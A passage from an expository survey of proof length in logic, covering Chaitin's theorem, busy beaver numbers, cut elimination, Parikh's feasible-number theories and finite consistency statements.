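Buss also uses Matiyasevich's theorem, to write his sentences as universal statements. He gives a second proof that avoids self-reference and is loosely based on a method of Richard Statman. Statman had shown in 1977 that the number of lines in a propositional proof matches its number of symbols up to a polynomial, if the proof may introduce abbreviations for long formulas.

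### Moving steps into computation

Line counts also depend on what counts as a step. The eight-line proof of 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, could count as a single calculation. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (Burel 2011) studies proofs in which rewriting rules replace some inferences. The checker applies these rules automatically, without adding to the line count. To prevent a whole proof search from being done by the rules without being counted, Burel requires that rewriting always lead to the same result and finish in a polynomial number of steps.

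Even very simple rules can shorten proofs by an unbounded number of lines. Let Add(x, y, z) mean that x + y = z. One rule replaces Add(0, y, y) with "true", and another removes a successor symbol S from both x and z. With these rules, each statement n + n = 2n has a one-line proof. With any finite set of axioms equivalent to the rules, the number of lines needed grows without bound as n increases.

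Burel applies the same idea to the higher orders. Each property A gets a term that names it, and rewriting turns "t belongs to the set named by A" into A(t). The set-existence axioms then have proofs of fixed length. For each order, a finite list of first-order axioms and a finite set of rewrite rules can reproduce every proof with at most a constant factor more lines, so no unbounded speedup remains between the two systems.

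The higher order is still needed, because the rewriting rules now contain its assumptions about sets. Burel shows that if the rules become ordinary axioms again, some proofs grow from a bounded to an unbounded number of lines, so computation accounts for part of the shortening. But even when computation counts toward proof length, those axioms give an unbounded speedup over the order below. Burel concludes that the ability to reason about higher-order objects seems to be what really shortens the proofs.

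Burel also turns the remaining axioms, including induction, into rewriting rules. Proofs again grow by at most a constant factor, but the rule for induction can make rewriting run forever. Burel therefore suggests treating induction as a rule of inference and leaving the rest to computation.

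## Chaitin's theorem on complexity and the dispute over it, from 1974

Speedup concerns sentences that the weaker theory can prove, but only with long proofs. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a proof of incompleteness that gives true sentences with no proof at all, one for almost every long string of bits. He argued that some truths are unprovable because they contain more information than the axioms do. Nobody disputes the theorem, but critics have attacked this explanation.

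### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A string of a million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can generate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced the concept independently between 1964 and 1966.

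Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant. If a 5,000-bit program in one language can run every program of another, complexity in the first language is at most 5,000 bits higher than in the second. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to a self-extracting archive, which carries its own decompression program.

Most strings are nearly incompressible. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2ᵏ strings have complexity below k. Therefore, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

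"C(x) ≤ k" is an existential sentence, which a single program can establish. "C(x) > k" is a universal sentence, because it means that no program of at most k bits outputs x, however long it runs. Trying all the short programs does not settle it, because some will still be running, and one of those might yet stop and output x.

### The theorem and its proof

Let T be an arithmetically sound theory containing Q. Chaitin's theorem states that there is a number c such that T does not prove "C(x) > c" for any string x. The proof runs as follows:

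1. For each number k, let P be the program that goes through all proofs in T until it finds one of a sentence "C(x) > k", for any x at all. It then outputs that x and stops.
2. P consists of a proof checker, a search loop and the number k. Only the last part depends on k, and it takes at most about 2 log k bits, including a marker for where the number ends.
3. Since k grows much faster than log k, P has fewer than k bits once k is large enough. Let c be such a k.
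4. Suppose T proves "C(x) > c" for some string. Then P stops and outputs a string x for which T proves this. Since P has fewer than c bits, C(x) is less than c. But T is sound, so C(x) is greater than c, which is a contradiction.

The idea comes from Berry's paradox. Bédard's version uses the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which has nineteen syllables. Chaitin's program looks for a string that T can prove to be complex.

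*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) shows that consistency is enough for the theorem. "C(x) > c" is a universal sentence, and a consistent theory T containing Q proves no false universal sentences. The paper also shows that T proves "C(x) ≤ c" for only finitely many strings, because T can prove that there are too few short programs to produce more. For every other string, T therefore proves neither "C(x) > c" nor "C(x) ≤ c".

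### A million coin tosses

Suppose a proof checker for ZFC and the search loop together take 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Since 100,000 has 17 binary digits, the program P with k = 100,000 has well under 100,000 bits. ZFC therefore cannot prove "C(x) > 100,000" for any string x. Shen also gives 100,000 as a rough upper limit on c for most natural choices of theory and language.

A million coin tosses produce a string x of a million bits. There are 2¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ such strings, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰·⁰⁰¹ strings have complexity at most 100,000, so the chance that x is one of them is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰·⁰⁰⁰. "C(x) > 100,000" is therefore almost certainly true, but ZFC cannot prove it.

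ZFC does prove, by the same counting, that some string of a million bits has complexity above 100,000, but it cannot prove this of any particular string. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce such a string. Salehi and Seraji show that a program can calculate a suitable c from a description of T, but that no program can then produce a string x for which "C(x) > c" is true. If one could, we could add that sentence to T as an axiom and repeat the procedure, and a program of fixed size would generate strings of ever higher complexity. Gödel's proof, in contrast, constructs its unprovable sentence explicitly.

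### Does the constant measure information?

Chaitin proposed a "heuristic principle" that a theory's theorems cannot be significantly more complex than the theory itself. *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, by Calude and Jürgensen, quotes and defends this principle. On this reading, the amount of information in the axioms is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the theorems, and c is only slightly larger.

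Taken literally, the principle is false. PA proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every n. If the binary digits of n come from a million coin tosses, the theorem for that n has a complexity of about a million bits, far more than the axioms of PA. Chaitin himself had noticed such cases. His theorem limits how complex T can prove a string to be, but it doesn't limit the complexity of T's theorems.

A second objection concerns the constant. Michiel van Lambalgen questioned in 1989 whether it measures the strength of a theory, and Panu Raatikainen argued in 1998 that its value is an accident of how one codes programs. For example, one can put a 1 in front of every program in any programming language, which raises all complexities by one bit and leaves the empty program, of 0 bits, unused. One can then define the empty program to search for a proof, in ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, of any sentence "C(x)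 > 0", where C is complexity in the new language, and to output the x from the first proof it finds. (This definition refers to itself, which Gödel's technique allows.) If the theory proved such a sentence, the empty program would output some x with C(x) = 0, and the theory would be inconsistent. So if it is consistent, it proves no string to have complexity above 0, and neither do Q, PA and ZFC. All four theories therefore have the constant 0 in this language, despite their very different strengths.

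In any one language, a stronger theory has at least as large a constant as a weaker one. But equal constants do not imply equal strength, and changing the language can make unequal constants equal.

In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen tried to defend the principle by changing the measure of complexity. Their measure, δ, is a sentence's complexity minus its length. They use Chaitin's version of complexity, in which each program has to mark its own end. As n grows, "n + 1 = 1 + n" gets longer as well as more complex, so its δ stays bounded. They prove that the theorems of any sound theory containing arithmetic have δ below some bound, and conclude that every sentence above the bound is unprovable.

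The weakness is that Calude and Jürgensen derive the bound from the grammar of formulas, which makes every well-formed formula slightly compressible, including false and unprovable sentences. The negation of a theorem, for instance, is one symbol longer than the theorem and has almost the same complexity, so a low δ does not indicate that a sentence is provable. They accept that the bound depends on how formulas are coded and does not measure a theory's power.

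They also conclude that the probability that a true sentence of n symbols is provable tends to zero as n grows. But they calculate proportions among all strings of n symbols, most of which are not sentences in an ordinary grammar. Among sentences alone, the provable share does not shrink to zero, because every sentence of the form "0 = 0 or B" is provable, and the few extra symbols reduce the number of choices for B by only a constant factor.

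### Complexity statements as axioms

T cannot prove true sentences of the form "C(x) > k" once k is large enough, but one could add them as axioms. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013), by Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues, shows that PA with all the true sentences of this form added proves every true universal sentence. These include Con(ZFC), if ZFC is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true.

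This is because complexities contain information about how long programs run. The true sentences "C(x) ≤ k" are already provable, so the new axioms give the exact complexity of every string. In PA with these axioms, we can then run all programs in parallel until each n-bit string has appeared as the output of a program of length equal to the string's complexity. Let t(n) be the number of steps this takes.

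Suppose that a program p of m bits ran for more than t(2m) steps and then stopped. A slightly longer program could run p, count its steps, use that count to find the complexity of every string of 2m bits, and output one whose complexity is at least 2m. But this program would have only a few more than m bits, so for large m it cannot output such a string. A program of m bits that is still running after t(2m) steps therefore never stops. Every universal sentence is equivalent to the claim that the program looking for a counterexample never stops, so one can prove a true universal sentence in PA by running this program for t(2m) steps.

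Bienvenu and colleagues show that far fewer axioms are enough, with just one sentence for each n, if the strings are chosen in a special way. But adding such sentences for most strings of every length can still leave the theory weak. These axioms contain unlimited information, which is further evidence that information and strength are different.

Adding a single random axiom to ZFC is very unlikely to make a given unprovable sentence provable. Suppose we add "C(x) > 100,000", where x is the string from the million coin tosses, and let A be a fixed sentence. If A followed from this axiom for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ different strings, ZFC could already prove A, because it proves by counting that at least one of those strings has complexity above 100,000. So if ZFC does not already prove A, the chance that the new axiom makes A provable is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰.

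This argument does not account for proof length. Going through 2¹⁰⁰·⁰⁰¹ strings is infeasible, while the proof from the random axiom might fit on a page. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* reports that random axioms can make proofs much shorter unless NP = PSPACE, meaning that NP contains every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ.

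### The surprise examination

Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used Chaitin's theorem to prove the second incompleteness theorem in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010). In the paradox, a teacher announces a surprise examination for next week. The students reason that it cannot be on the last day, because they would know the evening before. The same reasoning then excludes the day before that, and so on through the week. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) explains that, in the proof, the number of incompressible strings takes the place of the examination day.

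Let c be the constant for T, and let m be the number of strings of c + 1 bits with complexity above c. There are more strings of c + 1 bits than programs of at most c bits, so T proves that m is at least 1.

Suppose that T also proves its own consistency. If m were exactly 1, T could prove that every other string has a program of at most c bits, and therefore that the remaining string has complexity above c. By Chaitin's theorem, T would then be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in T, so T, which proves its own consistency, also proves that m is at least 2. If m were exactly 2, T could likewise prove that the two remaining strings have complexity above c, and would again be inconsistent, so T proves that m is at least 3. After at most 2ᶜ⁺¹ rounds, T proves that m is larger than the total number of strings, which is a contradiction. A consistent T therefore does not prove its own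 consistency.

No sentence in this argument refers to its own proof, but the argument is far less direct than Gödel's. With c = 100,000, it may need more than 10^30,000 rounds to reach the contradiction, whereas Gödel's method turns a proof of Con(T) in T into a contradiction without repeated rounds.

### Busy beavers

Turing machines make the same limit more concrete. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, its state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. This is BB(n), the nth busy beaver number. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (Michel, 2017) traces the search for its values up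 to that year.

| States | BB(n) | Proof published or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | trivial |
| 2 | 6 | Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 3 | 21 | Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | bbchallenge, 2 July 2024 |

BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function. If a program could calculate an upper bound on BB(n), another program could determine whether any machine halts by running the machine for that many steps.

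By 1990, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the five-state machine that takes 47,176,870 steps. Showing that no other five-state machine halts later took another 34 years, because it required a proof that each remaining machine halts sooner or runs forever. The proof, in *BB(5) = 47,176,870* by the online collaboration bbchallenge, reduces about 17 trillion five-state machines to about 180 million cases. The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checks it in roughly ten hours on a laptop. The first stage, which looks for loops, settles about 175 million of the cases (bbchallenge, *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 2025). In July 2026 contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, a translation begun with the AI model Claude (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026).

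BB(6) is unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, it is larger than the last of three numbers. The first is a power tower of 8 tens, and each of the others is a power tower with as many tens as the number before it. On 30 October 2026 BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 six-state machines that nobody had proved either to halt or to run forever. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly applying a simple arithmetical rule. Such problems are notoriously hard, but nobody has shown that ZFC cannot settle this one.

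There is such a result for larger machines. Consider a machine that goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency. If ZFC is sound, it does not prove that the machine halts either. ZFC also cannot prove any upper bound on BB(n), where n is the number of states of this machine. If it proved a bound b, it could also prove that the machine does not halt within b steps, and therefore that it never halts.

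Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. It relied on a result of the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a series of smaller machines that search for contradictions in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Leaving out that axiom doesn't change which machines one can prove to run forever. Andrew Wade reached 432 states in August 2025. The record fell four more times between 11 and 21 October 2026, the last three times with help from AI models. As of early November 2026, the smallest machine on the list has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October, and it comes with a formal verification made with Claude.

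ZFC proves the value of BB(5) but, if it is sound, cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n ≥ 215. The smallest number of states at which it fails is unknown. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF fails by 20 states and PA by 10.

The size of such a machine is a poor measure of the strength of the theory it searches. In February 2026 Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state design for ZF to other axioms. The version for PA has 372 states. The version for ZFC with subtle cardinals, which are far larger than the first inaccessible cardinal, has only 493, although this theory is much stronger than ZF.

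On 16 November 2026, a contributor used an OpenAI model to find a still smaller machine, with 192 states (theHigherGeometer, 2026). It searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative set theory. ZFC, unlike PA, can prove that New Foundations is consistent and hence that the machine runs forever, so the machine does not lower the record for ZFC.

### When longer proofs do not help

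If ZFC is consistent, it can prove by simulation, for each number n, that the 215-state machine does not halt within n steps. Adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom gives much shorter proofs of these statements when n is large, just as Con(PA) did for the sentences G(N). The axiom also makes it possible to prove that the machine never halts, which ZFC alone cannot prove.

A new axiom can shorten proofs even when it makes hardly anything new provable. If a sentence is chosen before the coin tosses and ZFC cannot prove it, adding "C(x) > 100,000" as an axiom will almost certainly not make it provable. But ZFC does not prove "C(x) > 100,000", so by the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, no computable function limits how much the new axiom shortens the proofs of ZFC's theorems.

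## What it costs to remove lemmas from a proof, 1978 to 1979

A new axiom shortens proofs but adds an assumption. Lemmas also shorten proofs, but they add no assumptions, because each lemma has its own proof from the same axioms. In pure logic, one can always remove them. In 1978 and 1979 Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently showed that removing them can make a proof grow by more than any fixed number of exponentials.

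### The cut rule

In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent calculus, a system of logic in which each line has the form "if all of these statements hold, then at least one of those holds". Lemmas enter through a single rule, called cut. In its simplest form, it lets us infer "the axioms imply B" from "the axioms imply A" and "the axioms together with A imply B". The lemma A can be any formula, and it disappears from the conclusion. Every other rule keeps the formulas of its premises as parts of its conclusion, apart from changes to the terms inside them.

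Gentzen proved that the other rules are enough. Suppose we prove a lemma that every x has some property P, then use it for three particular objects. We can instead copy the lemma's proof three times, replacing x with a different one of these objects each time. The statements that these objects have P are still lemmas, but they are simpler, and we can continue the procedure on them. Each round reduces the depth of the deepest lemmas by one logical symbol. It can also make the proof exponentially longer, because the copied parts may contain other lemmas whose proofs must be copied too.

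Logicians accept this because cut-free proofs are easy to analyse. Every formula in such a proof is part of the theorem, though its terms may differ. Pure logic is therefore consistent, because a contradiction has no parts from which to build a cut-free proof. If the theorem states that some x passes a simple test, a cut-free proof gives a finite list of terms, at least one of which passes. A program that searches for cut-free proofs also never has to guess a lemma. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, adds that logicians use cut elimination to compare the strength of formal systems.

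Let d be the depth of the deepest lemma in a proof, meaning the largest number of logical symbols nested inside each other, and let h be the number of steps on the longest path from an axiom to the theorem. Then the theorem has a cut-free proof, one without lemmas, whose number of steps is at most an exponential tower of d + 1 twos with h on top. Pudlák also gives a limit based on the proof's length instead of its depth. If the theorem itself is shallow and its shortest proof is n symbols long, the formulas in that proof have depth at most proportional to √n, so the number of twos in the tower is also at most proportional to √n.

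This is enormous, but a program can compute it, unlike any upper bound on the savings from a new axiom such as Con(PA). Pudlák finds it surprising that the usual systems for first-order logic fall into just two classes, those with cut or something equivalent and those without. Within each class, switching systems changes proof lengths by at most a fixed number of exponentials.

### Reaching 65,536 in five steps

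Pudlák's version of the lower bound uses a very weak arithmetic with addition, powers of two and a predicate I. Only two axioms mention I: I(0) holds, and if I(x) holds, then so does I(x + 1). The arithmetic has no induction. Let e(n) be the number we get by starting from 0 and applying "2 to the power of" n times, which equals the tower function at n − 1. The theorem to prove is that the axioms imply I(e(n)).

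The obvious proof derives I(1), I(2), I(3) and so on, and uses the successor axiom e(n) times. A much shorter proof uses lemmas about larger jumps. Let I₁(x) mean "for every y, if I(y), then I(y + 2ˣ)". In other words, adding 2ˣ to a number in I never leads out of I. Define I₂ from I₁ in the same way, then I₃ from I₂, and so on, and write I₀ for I itself. If I_k contains 0, and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, then the next predicate has these properties:

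- I_{k+1}(0) holds, because 2⁰ is 1, and adding 1 does not lead out of I_k.
- If I_{k+1}(x) holds, then so does I_{k+1}(x + 1), because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹.
- If I_{k+1}(x) holds, then so does I_k(2ˣ), by taking y = 0.

The first two properties are the ones we assumed about I_k, so we can repeat the construction. Each use of the third property lowers the level by one and replaces n with 2ⁿ. Starting from I₅(0), it gives I₄(1), I₃(2), I₂(4), I₁(16) and finally I(65,536).

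This takes 3n − 1 lemmas and n final steps. For n = 5, there are 14 lemmas, each with a proof of a few lines in ordinary mathematical writing. The successor axiom for I appears only once, in the proof of I₁(0), with a variable in place of a number.

| n | Last part of the proof with lemmas | Lines needed without cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I₁(0), I(1) | at least 1 |
| 2 | I₂(0), I₁(1), I(2) | at least 2 |
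| 3 | I₃(0), I₂(1), I₁(2), I(4) | at least 4 |
| 4 | I₄(0), I₃(1), I₂(2), I₁(4), I(16) | at least 16 |
| 5 | I₅(0), I₄(1), I₃(2), I₂(4), I₁(16), I(65,536) | at least 65,536 |

The definition of I_{k+1} mentions I_k twice, so the formulas, written out in full, double in length at each level. Pudlák avoids this with a trick of Solovay's. He defines a formula that records whether I_k(x) is true or false, so that the two mentions can share a single copy of it. The length of the whole proof in symbols then stays below a fixed power of n.

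### Why a cut-free proof cannot skip a number

Without cuts, the predicates I₁, I₂ and so on are unavailable, because they are not parts of the theorem. The proof can use the successor axiom only for particular terms, as in "if I(7), then I(8)". Together, the cases it uses must imply I(e(n)) by propositional logic alone.

Suppose the proof uses fewer than e(n) cases of the successor axiom. Then for some number i below e(n), it never uses "if I(i), then I(i + 1)". Let I(x) mean "x is at most i". Then I(0) is true. For numbers below i, both halves of the successor axiom are true, and for numbers above i, the first half is false, so every case in the proof is true. The axioms about addition and powers don't mention I and are also true. But I(e(n)) is false, so the cases in the proof don't imply it. A cut-free proof therefore needs a separate case of the successor axiom for every number below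 e(n), and each case adds at least one line.

This argument fails for the proof with lemmas because that proof uses the successor axiom for all numbers at once, and "at most i" does not satisfy the general axiom, whatever i is.

For lemmas of depth d, Orevkov's original examples need a stack of about d/4 twos, and later ones by Philipp Gerhardy need about d/2. Buss raised this to d minus a small constant by rewriting the predicates I_k so that each level adds one to the depth instead of two. This nearly matches the upper limit of d + 1 twos with h on top. Buss's result also refuted a published upper limit that used only about half as many twos.

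The saving depends on using lemmas repeatedly. For example, the proof of the second property of I_{k+1} applies the same assumption twice to add 2ˣ twice. Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, studies this repetition by drawing arrows that follow each formula through a proof. The arrows can form a loop only if the proof uses cuts and merges two copies of a formula into one. For a predicate much like I, Carbone proves that short proofs about very large numbers must contain loops, and that removing the loops also lengthens the proofs by more than any fixed number of exponentials.

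### Boolos's defence of lemmas

The growth in proof length matters when choosing a formal system, even for teaching. Some logic textbooks use the method of trees, a cut-free method that tests an argument by looking for a counterexample. Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, compared it with natural deduction, which allows lemmas. In a passage quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck 2022), Boolos argues that the main advantage of natural deduction is that one can prove subsidiary conclusions and then use them, and that its closer resemblance to ordinary reasoning is less important.

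Heck was replying to Harvey Friedman, who had given the example of reaching a stack of eight twos. By the count above, this takes 26 lemmas and nine final steps. Friedman estimated that the proof would take about ten pages of normal mathematical text, while a cut-free proof would not fit into the solar system. He knew of no comparable blowup for a theorem that mathematicians already cared about. In 1987 Boolos described an inference whose first-order proofs are infeasibly long even with lemmas.

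### Wrong steps that act as lemmas

Allowing some incorrect steps can shorten cut-free proofs by a similar amount. Aguilera and Baaz (2016), in *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter*, begin with the trivial statement that if Gödel is Austrian, then Gödel is Austrian. They then infer that if Gödel is Austrian, then everyone is, which does not follow. They conclude that there is a person such that, if that person is Austrian, then everyone is. This conclusion is a logical truth, because if everyone is Austrian, any person will do, and otherwise we can pick someone who is not.

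Their system allows such steps if the proof as a whole meets three conditions. Baaz and Gamsakhurdia (2026), in *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts*, derive a wrong conclusion for each condition that one drops. Here are the conditions, with everyday versions of the mistakes:

| Condition | Possible result without it |
|---|---|
| The name does not occur in the final conclusion | If Gödel is Austrian, everyone is |
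| The names do not depend on each other in a circle | If everyone has a mother, someone is everyone's mother |
| Each name serves in only one such step | If someone is Austrian, everyone is |

To show that the conclusions are correct, Aguilera and Baaz replace each wrong step with an extra assumption, such as "if Gödel is Austrian, then everyone is". Because of the three conditions, they can weaken this to "there is someone such that, if that person is Austrian, then everyone is", which is provable in logic alone. One cut then removes the assumption. A wrong step therefore acts as a lemma, and it shortens proofs little in a system that already has cut, since Baaz and Gamsakhurdia note that translating between the two systems then lengthens proofs by at most a constant factor.

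However, no fixed number of exponentials bounds the difference in length between cut-free proofs in the two systems. Aguilera and Baaz start from Statman's theorems and their short proofs with lemmas. For each lemma A, they add the harmless assumption "if A, then A" to the theorem. A is now part of the theorem, so a cut-free proof can use it and stay short. Next they move the quantifiers of these assumptions to the front, which breaks A up. Cut-free proofs with wrong steps can still follow the short proof, but ordinary cut-free proofs become almost as long as they would be without the assumptions.

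The drawback is that an intermediate line may now be false, so only checking the whole proof guarantees the conclusion.

### Inconsistent theories without a short contradiction

Eight years before Orevkov's result, Parikh used the gap between proofs with and without cuts to construct inconsistent theories in which every proof of a contradiction is too long to write down. The idea came from doubts about very large numbers. According to Carbone, Alexander Esenin-Volpin had proposed a set of "feasible" numbers that contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, but stays below a limit such as 10¹². This resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

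Esenin-Volpin's proposal, written as axioms and combined with ordinary arithmetic, leads to a contradiction with a short proof. Call a number safe if adding it to a feasible number always gives a feasible number. Then 1 is safe, and if x is safe, so are x + 1 and 2x. Since 10¹² has 40 binary digits, it can be reached from 1 in fewer than 80 such steps, so it is safe. Because 0 is feasible, 0 + 10¹² is feasible too, which contradicts the axiom that 10¹² is not feasible.

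In 1971 Parikh chose a limit θ so large that even with lemmas there is no short proof that θ is feasible. His theory adds to PA a predicate F, for "feasible", and axioms stating that 0 is feasible, that sums, products and successors of feasible numbers are feasible, that every number below a feasible one is feasible, and that θ is not feasible. Induction may not be used on formulas containing F, since a few lines would then prove that every number is feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, because starting from F(0) and applying the successor axiom θ times proves F(θ).

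Pudlák explains why every contradiction is long, using a simpler version in which F only has to contain 0 and the successors of its members. Let θ be e(2¹⁰⁰), and suppose there were a contradiction of n symbols, with n well below 2¹⁰⁰. Removing the cuts would give a proof no longer than about e(n), which is less than θ, so the proof could not use the successor axiom for every number below θ. As before, we could interpret F as "at most i" for some number i that the proof leaves out. Everything the proof assumes would then be true, so it could not reach a contradiction. The shortest contradiction therefore has roughly 2¹⁰⁰ symbols or more, which would fill a trillion exabytes at one byte per symbol. Carbone shows that Parikh's own bound is optimal.

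Buss reports in a survey of Parikh's work that any sentence without F that has a short enough proof in Parikh's theory is also a theorem of PA. Some of these proofs rely on the inconsistent axioms. Suppose we can prove in a few lines that some large number t is feasible. If t were at least θ, then θ would be feasible too, which the axioms deny, so t must be less than θ. This proves a true inequality without calculating θ, and Carbone suggests that the inconsistent theory may therefore have shorter proofs than PA.

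People often trust a theory such as ZFC partly because nobody has found a contradiction in it despite long use. Parikh's theory would pass the same test. The lack of a known contradiction is evidence only that there is no short and easily found one. Pudlák mentions finitists who think the only meaningful question is whether such a contradiction exists. Parikh's theory might be good enough for them, since its short proofs give only theorems of PA.

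But an inconsistent theory with no feasible contradiction can also have short proofs of false statements. For N = 10¹⁰⁰, G(N) is the sentence that states that it has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols. PA proves G(N), so adding the negation of G(N) to PA makes an inconsistent theory. Any contradiction in this theory would yield a proof of G(N) in PA that is not much longer. If PA is consistent, that proof has at least N symbols, so nobody could ever write the contradiction down. The negation of G(N) is then a false statement about numbers, but the new theory proves it in one line because it is an axiom.

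Both theories are artificial, and anyone who knows how they were built can see what is wrong with them. They therefore give no particular reason to doubt ZFC. But they show that confidence in ZFC's consistency, or in the truth of its arithmetical theorems, needs further support, such as the picture of sets built up in levels.

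## Proofs that no short contradiction exists, 1979 to 1986

A consistent theory with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but it does prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction. Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction of at most n symbols", called a finite consistency statement. If T is consistent, even Q proves Con(T, n) by exhaustive search, the method that proved G(N). However, the number of strings to check grows exponentially with n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. With an alphabet of nine symbols, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁵ strings of at most 100 symbols.

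The only question is therefore how long T's shortest proof of Con(T, n) is. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) traces this question to Gödel, through a 1967 report by Kreisel. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved in an unpublished manuscript that, for large n, the proof needs at least nᵃ symbols for some fixed a > 0. He also asked whether some fixed power of n is enough, and in 1986 Pudlák proved that it is for PA, ZFC and many other theories.

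### The lower bound

Friedman's argument follows Gödel's proof of the second incompleteness theorem but keeps count of the symbols. It uses the sentence G(m) again, now for T instead of PA: "this sentence has no proof in T of fewer than m symbols". If T is consistent, every proof of G(m) has at least m symbols. So if T can derive G(m) from Con(T, n) in a few symbols, any proof of Con(T, n) must have nearly m symbols. The following steps show how large m can be for a given n:

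1. Suppose T had a proof of G(m) with fewer than m symbols.
2. Checking that proof is a finite calculation. Written out as a proof in T, it shows that G(m) has a proof of fewer than m symbols, which is the negation of G(m). Since a checker runs in polynomial time, this takes at most a fixed power of m symbols. Let us say it takes m².
3. The two proofs together give a contradiction in T of little more than m² + m symbols, which is less than 2m² for large m.
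4. So if T has no contradiction of at most 2m² symbols, G(m) is true.

T can formalize this reasoning for all m at once. Substituting a particular m gives a proof of "if Con(T, 2m²), then G(m)" whose length is at most a fixed power of log m. For n = 2m², any proof of Con(T, n) therefore needs almost m symbols, or about √(n/2).

The exponent depends on how many symbols the calculation in step 2 takes. Friedman (2017) explains in *774*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that the 1979 manuscript also used the estimate of m² symbols, but used it twice and so reached only the fourth root of n. He now suspects that the calculation takes only m symbols times a logarithmic factor. A shorter calculation gives a higher lower bound, so logicians improve the bound by finding short proofs of other sentences. In 1987 Pudlák raised it to a constant multiple of n/(log n)². His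 result is for a version of first-order logic with an extra rule that lets us name an object once we have proved that it exists, so that we don't have to repeat its definition at each mention.

In *My Forty Years on His Shoulders* (2006), Friedman calls the lower bound "finite second incompleteness". The bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), it could prove each Con(T, n) in about log n symbols by substituting n, and for large n this is shorter than the bound allows. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017), Pudlák calls this route to Gödel's theorem unnatural but sometimes useful.

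One use of the lower bound is to strengthen the second theorem for theories with little induction. Such a theory may prove that 0 is "small", that x + 1 is small whenever x is, and that every number below a small number is small, but not that all numbers are small. In 1985 Pudlák showed that a consistent T of this kind does not even prove that it has no contradiction of small length. T can prove that any given n is small in about (log n)² symbols, by repeated doubling, just as 10¹² has a short proof of feasibility in Esenin-Volpin's theory. If T also proved that no contradiction has a small length, it would prove Con(T, n) in about (log n)² symbols, which is fewer than the lower bound allows.

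### Defining truth up to a limited depth

Arithmetic of order 2 proves Con(PA) by showing that every line of every proof in PA is true. T cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but the formulas in a proof of n symbols have depth at most n, and T can define truth up to that depth. Pudlák calculated the length of the resulting proof for theories with finitely many axioms that can encode finite lists of their own objects:

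1. Define truth for formulas of depth 0, and then define truth for each further depth from truth for the one before. The obvious definition mentions the previous one several times and would grow exponentially. Solovay's trick, which kept the predicates I_k short, reduces this to a single mention. The definition for depth n then has at most a fixed power of n symbols.
2. Prove that the axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth for formulas of depth up to n.
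3. Let J(x) mean "every line is true in every proof that has at most x symbols and formulas of depth at most n". J(0) holds because there are no such proofs, and by step 2, J(x) implies J(x + 1).
4. Derive J(1), J(2) and so on up to J(n). Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof of at most n symbols ends with it.

Each step takes at most a fixed power of n symbols, so the whole proof does too. A proof by exhaustive search is much longer because it must identify a separate fault in every string. The proof by truth definitions covers all strings at once, using a property that all axioms have, that the rules preserve, and that 0 = 1 lacks.

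PA and ZFC have infinitely many axioms, but these come from a few templates. In PA, for example, a single induction axiom about truth up to depth n shows that all the induction axioms up to that depth are true. For some other theories with infinitely many axioms, the polynomial bound fails if one of Pudlák's conjectures about weaker theories is true.

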